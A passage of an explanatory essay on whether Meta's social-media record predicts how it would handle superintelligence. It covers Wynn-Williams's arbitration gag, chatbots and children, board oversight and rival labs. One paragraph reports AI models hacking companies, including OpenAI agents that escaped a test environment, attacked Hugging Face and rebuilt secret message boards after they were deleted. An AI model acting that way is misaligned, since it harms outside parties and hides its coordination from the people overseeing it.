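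Facebook investigated Kaplan in 2017 and cleared him. Swartz later called his conduct "above reproach", which is hard to reconcile with the emails. Meta says that it fired Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that she had made misleading allegations. She says that she received the highest rating available to her in early 2016 and a poor one from Kaplan a year later, and that Facebook closed the investigation while she was still collecting evidence for it. She and Swartz disagree about why that evidence never arrived. Outsiders can't resolve this without the investigation file, and the dispute gives both sides a motive to slant their accounts.

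### What the arbitrator decided

Two weeks after her dismissal in August 2017, Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that, by Meta's account, she accepted $780,000. She promised to make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and to take disputes to private arbitration. Meta promised not to disparage her. She now says she signed under duress, because her family needed the health insurance and Facebook owed her more than $300,000 for work expenses, including Zuckerberg's hotel rooms.

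Meta started arbitration against Wynn-Williams on March 7, 2025, four days before her book came out. An emergency arbitrator held a hearing without her, after Meta sent the notice to an email address that she says was defunct. On March 12 he ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop criticising Meta, "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". The book stayed on sale because he had no power over the publishers, who had not agreed to arbitration.

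The order therefore did not address whether the book was true. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, wrote that day that the ruling affirmed that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published". The ruling affirmed no such thing, as the copy on Meta's own website shows. The episode is minor, but Meta clearly misdescribed a document in public. The company's later statement that an arbitrator "already ruled" that the book broke the contract is more accurate, though the ruling was only preliminary. A second arbitrator scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, and no result had become public by early December.

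Meta wants $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach, along with other damages and her proceeds from the book. *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers* (Doctorow, 2026) puts the demand at $111 million, which would mean 2,220 breaches if it included nothing else. In March 2026 Meta also asked for penalties over her appearances at British events about AI and digital warfare. A Meta lawyer attended and photographed one of them. She says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book. In May she sat on a panel at the Hay Festival and did not speak. Meta asked the arbitrator to penalise her for that too, partly because the other panellists were critics of the company.

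Her lawsuit asks a federal court to cancel the order and the agreement, relying partly on Meta's promises. In 2018 the company said that it would no longer force employees to arbitrate sexual-harassment claims, and in 2022 it told shareholders that its employment agreements did not stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. These promises help her with the passages on Kaplan, but much less with those on China, which are not workplace complaints. Meta can also argue that a severance agreement is not an employment agreement. TechRadar's *Court rules Meta's mass layoff severance agreements were illegal* reports that a labour judge found similar clauses unlawful in the agreements Meta gave to staff it laid off in 2022, but that case did not cover hers.

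At a hearing on August 20, Meta's lawyers argued that Wynn-Williams had agreed to arbitration when she took the money. By early December, the judge had issued no public decision, and the order still bound her. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her November essay for *The Guardian*, in which she wrote that she was scared and had begun to censor herself.

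### Enforcing the contract

Meta's answer, that she accepted the terms and a large payment, is a serious one, because she was a lawyer and a senior executive, and companies commonly pay for this kind of promise. Her agreement may entitle Meta to silence her, but it doesn't explain why Meta chose to. Maitlis (2026), in *Emily Maitlis's diary*, accuses the company of trying to erase Wynn-Williams instead of fighting her allegations. Meta has denied the allegations in general terms but has never sued her for defamation, which would have made the truth of the book the main issue. That is only weak evidence that the book is accurate, because American law makes such cases hard to win and a lawsuit would have let her lawyers demand Meta's internal files.

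The contract did not stop her from going to the authorities. She sent a 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 and testified to the Senate while the order was in force. But the emergency arbitrator suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators, in case they repeated her criticisms. In a November 2026 lecture, she argued that similar contracts could silence people who see dangers in AI development, because "the people who know are on the inside", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

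The order also makes her account harder to check. If a reporter asks her whether the counters in Taiwan were ever switched on, or why she thought DeepSeek was built on Llama, she can't answer without risking another claim for $50,000.

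## Does the social-media record show how Meta would handle superintelligence?

Several critics answered Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay on superintelligence by pointing to Facebook's history. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, technology journalist Casey Newton recalls Zuckerberg's earlier promise that giving everyone the tools of mass communication would bring a new era of civic engagement. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Meta's rival Anthropic, thinks it is "no coincidence" that Zuckerberg made a new utopian promise after the old one had failed.

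Zuckerberg may have believed his prediction, so its failure doesn't prove bad faith. Newton's better objection is that, while Facebook could release a product, see what went wrong and fix it, Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

In *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"* (2026), the business author Josh Bernoff argues that Zuckerberg has a history of high-minded statements that gave cover to harmful algorithms, and that companies that are behind always favour openness because it erodes the leaders' advantage. If Meta catches up with the leading labs, its conduct will test the claim about openness. For now its approach is mixed. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that on the day of the essay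 Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer, and promised developers a way to access the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

Few people who apply Meta's record to superintelligence name Haugen, Béjar or Wynn-Williams, and Newton and Bernoff name none of them. Cadwalladr names Haugen but is warning about AI companies in general. The whistleblowers' influence is mostly indirect. For example, Newton cites New Mexico's public-nuisance case, which is part of a wave of lawsuits that Haugen's documents helped set off.

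### What the whistleblowers think of Meta's AI

In *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'* (Nolan, 2026), Haugen says Zuckerberg is "playing with fire" because he wants a positive legacy. She thinks he opposes regulation so that nothing constrains him until he catches up with the leading labs. She has seen no change in Meta's culture since she left.

Yet she blames his circumstances more than his character. "It's not that Mark is evil," she told Connor in *Facebook whistleblower*, and she sees nothing "intrinsically special" about Facebook. Societies took 150 years to develop safety tests for physical products, and Meta was the first company to sell an intangible, personalised product on such a scale. She expects Zuckerberg to keep making bad decisions until those conditions change. If she is right, the record is a warning about any company in Meta's position.

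Haugen also thinks that Meta responds to pressure. She told El País in June 2026 that for about two years after her leak the company seemed to have understood that it had to change, hiring many people and building safety systems. Then Elon Musk fired the safety staff at Twitter, now X, without suffering for it, and the rest of the industry followed. She says in *Meta will complain for as long as it can* (Jahn 2026) that Meta hurried out private accounts and parental controls in 2024 because Australia was considering a social-media ban for children. Her account gives fairly good reason to think that regulation would work, but little reason to trust Meta unsupervised.

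Frances Haugen wants the law to require independent auditors at every AI company, as it does at banks. She also thinks helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI, according to Here & Now's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026).

Béjar testified in August about social media, but the company culture he blamed could easily spread to Meta's AI lab. Wynn-Williams has made the most specific claims about Meta and AI, though her claim about Llama and the Chinese military is among the weakest parts of her evidence.

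### Chatbots and children

The most direct evidence comes from an AI product that Meta has already released. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal standards that let Meta's chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, as Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) recounts. Haugen had given her documents to the same reporter, Jeff Horwitz. Meta removed the examples only after the press asked about them, according to The Decoder. It said they were errors that contradicted its policies, but Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had all approved the standards.

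Horwitz also reported, citing two unnamed people, that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that they were launching digital companions too cautiously and that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring (quoted in Common Dreams). Meta had no comment. In an internal message made public in New Mexico's lawsuit in January 2026, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls on the chatbots and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the same documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that younger users should not get sexually explicit chatbots, which he could have done while also rejecting parental controls.

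Meta did change its products after the Reuters report. Within weeks, it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. It announced parental controls that October, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. These restrictions are real, but they followed much the same pattern as private accounts for teenagers, in which staff proposed a protection years before the company introduced it under public pressure.

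Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Tech Policy Press that Meta's "flagrant disregard for young people's safety isn't new". He added that young people once had to seek out companion apps, but Meta was putting companions in front of nearly all of them.

So Meta's social-media record does bear on AI, at least on the AI that Meta sells to consumers. But a flirtatious chatbot is quite like a social-media product, since both earn more the longer people use them. How Meta handled the chatbot is weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

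A 2026 incident is closer to the dangers of superintelligence than the social-media record is. Days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, news broke that a Meta model had hacked another company, one of at least three recent cases of AI models doing so, according to Chan and Ortutay. In another, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Platformer reported that the agents had coordinated through secret message boards, which they rebuilt after OpenAI deleted them. Meta evidently can't control its models reliably, but neither can its rivals. Evidence that Meta's leaders had ignored a warning would connect the incident to what the whistleblowers revealed, but none is public.

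### Meta's case

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking, saying that widely available AI would help defenders find and repair weaknesses.

The argument works best where defence is about as easy as attack. It is much weaker for an engineered virus, which could spread for months before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine, however many people had capable AI assistants. Zuckerberg writes that labs should keep reducing biological risks in their models, that this risk calls for humility, and that labs should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

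According to the states, Zuckerberg also wanted evidence of harm before he would ban cosmetic-surgery filters. Meta could have switched off a filter in a day, but it can't recall an open-weights model once people have downloaded it. Wanting evidence of harm before acting is the closest match between the social-media record and the plan for superintelligence, and the comparison holds even if Zuckerberg is neither dishonest nor greedy.

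His account of alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, has a similar weakness. He argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have aligned them with individuals' interests. But billions of people use Meta's apps, and Béjar told him that half of Instagram's users had a bad experience there every week. People will adopt a product that serves some of their interests and damages others, especially if their friends already use it.

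Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in November. In *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. Wang said that this future was not inevitable and that the industry should depart from its default path. He also defended Meta, saying that it invests more in safety every day and that Zuckerberg wants all labs to devote most of their computing power to serving people. Zuckerberg does propose this in his essay, where he also writes that letting an AI direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself", provided that people keep the balance of power. The two men don't contradict each other outright, but Wang seems to worry about the technology itself,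 while Zuckerberg worries mainly about monopoly.

Meta also has written rules in its Frontier AI Framework, which, as first published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It commits Meta to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe the company could not prevent, and to withhold one that would make such a catastrophe significantly more likely. Facebook had nothing comparable for Instagram. The framework's weakness is that Meta itself judges whether a model meets these criteria.

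### Can the board bind Zuckerberg?

The most concrete safeguard in the August essay is a new role for Meta's directors, who will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

In a dispute, the directors could refuse to approve a model. But Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace them at the next annual meeting, so they can restrain him only as long as he accepts it. Their power to refuse still has some value, because a refusal would leave a record, a director could resign in protest, and Zuckerberg would find it embarrassing to override a safeguard he had urged other companies to copy. The safeguard would be stronger if outside shareholders could veto the removal of directors who review safety.

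The board's power also starts only at release, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an agent that OpenAI was still testing internally. Zuckerberg himself writes that the most dangerous course would be for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, yet the structure he describes gives the board no say over whether Meta does this.

Meta has shared power before, with limited results. In *Manifesto Destiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists two examples. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on some of its policies, but a vote bound the company only if 30% of users took part. In 2012 about 88% of voters opposed changes that included ending the votes, but fewer than 1% of users had voted, and Facebook went ahead. In 2020 it launched the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about individual posts and recommends policy. Frazier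 judges that the board has largely fallen short of expectations. Meta has adopted many of the board's recommendations, so Bernoff's claim that it ignores such bodies is overstated. But when Meta loosened its rules on speech in January 2025, the board complained that it had acted "hastily" and outside its regular procedure.

Even so, Frazier is sympathetic to the essay. He agrees with Zuckerberg that a few unrepresentative people at a few labs should not decide how AI spreads, and he thinks Meta's open models could challenge the influence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But he doubts that Meta will follow through, and advises supporters of open AI not to rely on Meta alone. In Chan and Ortutay's article, Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future also backs open-source AI, but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

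### How much carries over

There is most reason to expect Meta to act as it did before where the conditions are the same. Zuckerberg still has the final say, and he is under at least as much commercial pressure. He has committed enormous sums to computing power and writes that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. Outsiders still depend heavily on what Meta chooses to tell them, and a jury has found that it deceived the public about dangers to children.

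Many of the people at Meta are also new, and some are openly worried. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to develop a way to slow AI down, and Platformer reports that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among them. But good staff are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Facebook had capable people who proposed protections for teenagers, and their proposals ran into trouble when they reached the company's top executives.

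Governments are paying attention earlier than they did with Instagram. Frazier describes a federal plan to screen frontier models for up to a month before release. Zuckerberg would rather give officials access to unfinished models, so they can prepare without delaying the launch. That could work well and might even give officials more time. But Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. If Haugen is right that Meta improves mainly under threat, this political effort matters more than anything in the essay.

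A more serious objection is that a catastrophe would hurt Meta too. Instagram could make some teenagers miserable for years while Meta's profits rose, but Meta would not profit from a pandemic that its model helped to start. This gives Zuckerberg a reason for caution that he didn't have with social media.

It may not be enough of a reason, because Meta can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is $1 billion, less than its gain, but the expected damage to everyone else is $100 billion. A perfectly selfish but rational company would release the model, and one that was slow to believe in unmeasured harms would do so even more readily. Any developer with shareholders has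 this incentive.

### Is Meta worse than its rivals?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D, about level with Musk's xAI. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control. These grades are some evidence that Meta was behind the leaders, but they predate the Muse models and the board's new powers.

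OpenAI has a troubling record of its own. Families have sued it for wrongful death over ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That year it also emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their shares, a practice it then dropped. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Strong boards are also hard to find outside Meta. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days even though he had no controlling stake.

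OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model and delayed its release when it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Meta's critics doubt that Zuckerberg would make such a costly decision. Meta has not publicly faced an equivalent test.

Comparing the companies by their scandals also favors those that don't study the harm they do, because research on harm creates documents that can leak. Haugen's slides exist because Facebook employed people to ask teenagers whether Instagram made them feel worse.

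Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, says that the company drew the wrong lesson from this. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025) states that lawyers blocked entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and that they edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak. Meta has rejected such claims, pointing to nearly 180 studies on subjects such as youth safety that it had approved in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. If Sattizahn is right, a shortage of damaging documents from recent years is weak evidence that Meta has improved.

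Counting incidents also makes AI companies that disclose more look worse, since much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's rogue agents comes from OpenAI's own reports. Nolan reports that Haugen thinks AI companies publish far more research than Facebook ever did, but questions whether it reflects what happens inside them. The risk of penalising disclosure is a good reason not to rank Meta last on the basis of the Facebook Files, but it doesn't excuse what Meta did once it had the findings.

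### Whether anyone should build it

After Meta's hacking incident, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked what made the company "think they — or anyone — could control" something far more capable than people. He wants governments to bring about a pause on advanced AI. In October 2025 his institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

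Aguirre considers Meta's history almost irrelevant, because a company with a spotless record would face the same problem of control. Haugen disagrees with him about the remedy. She told Nolan that "we have never done a prohibition where we could properly check", and expects that whoever refused to join a slowdown would win the race.
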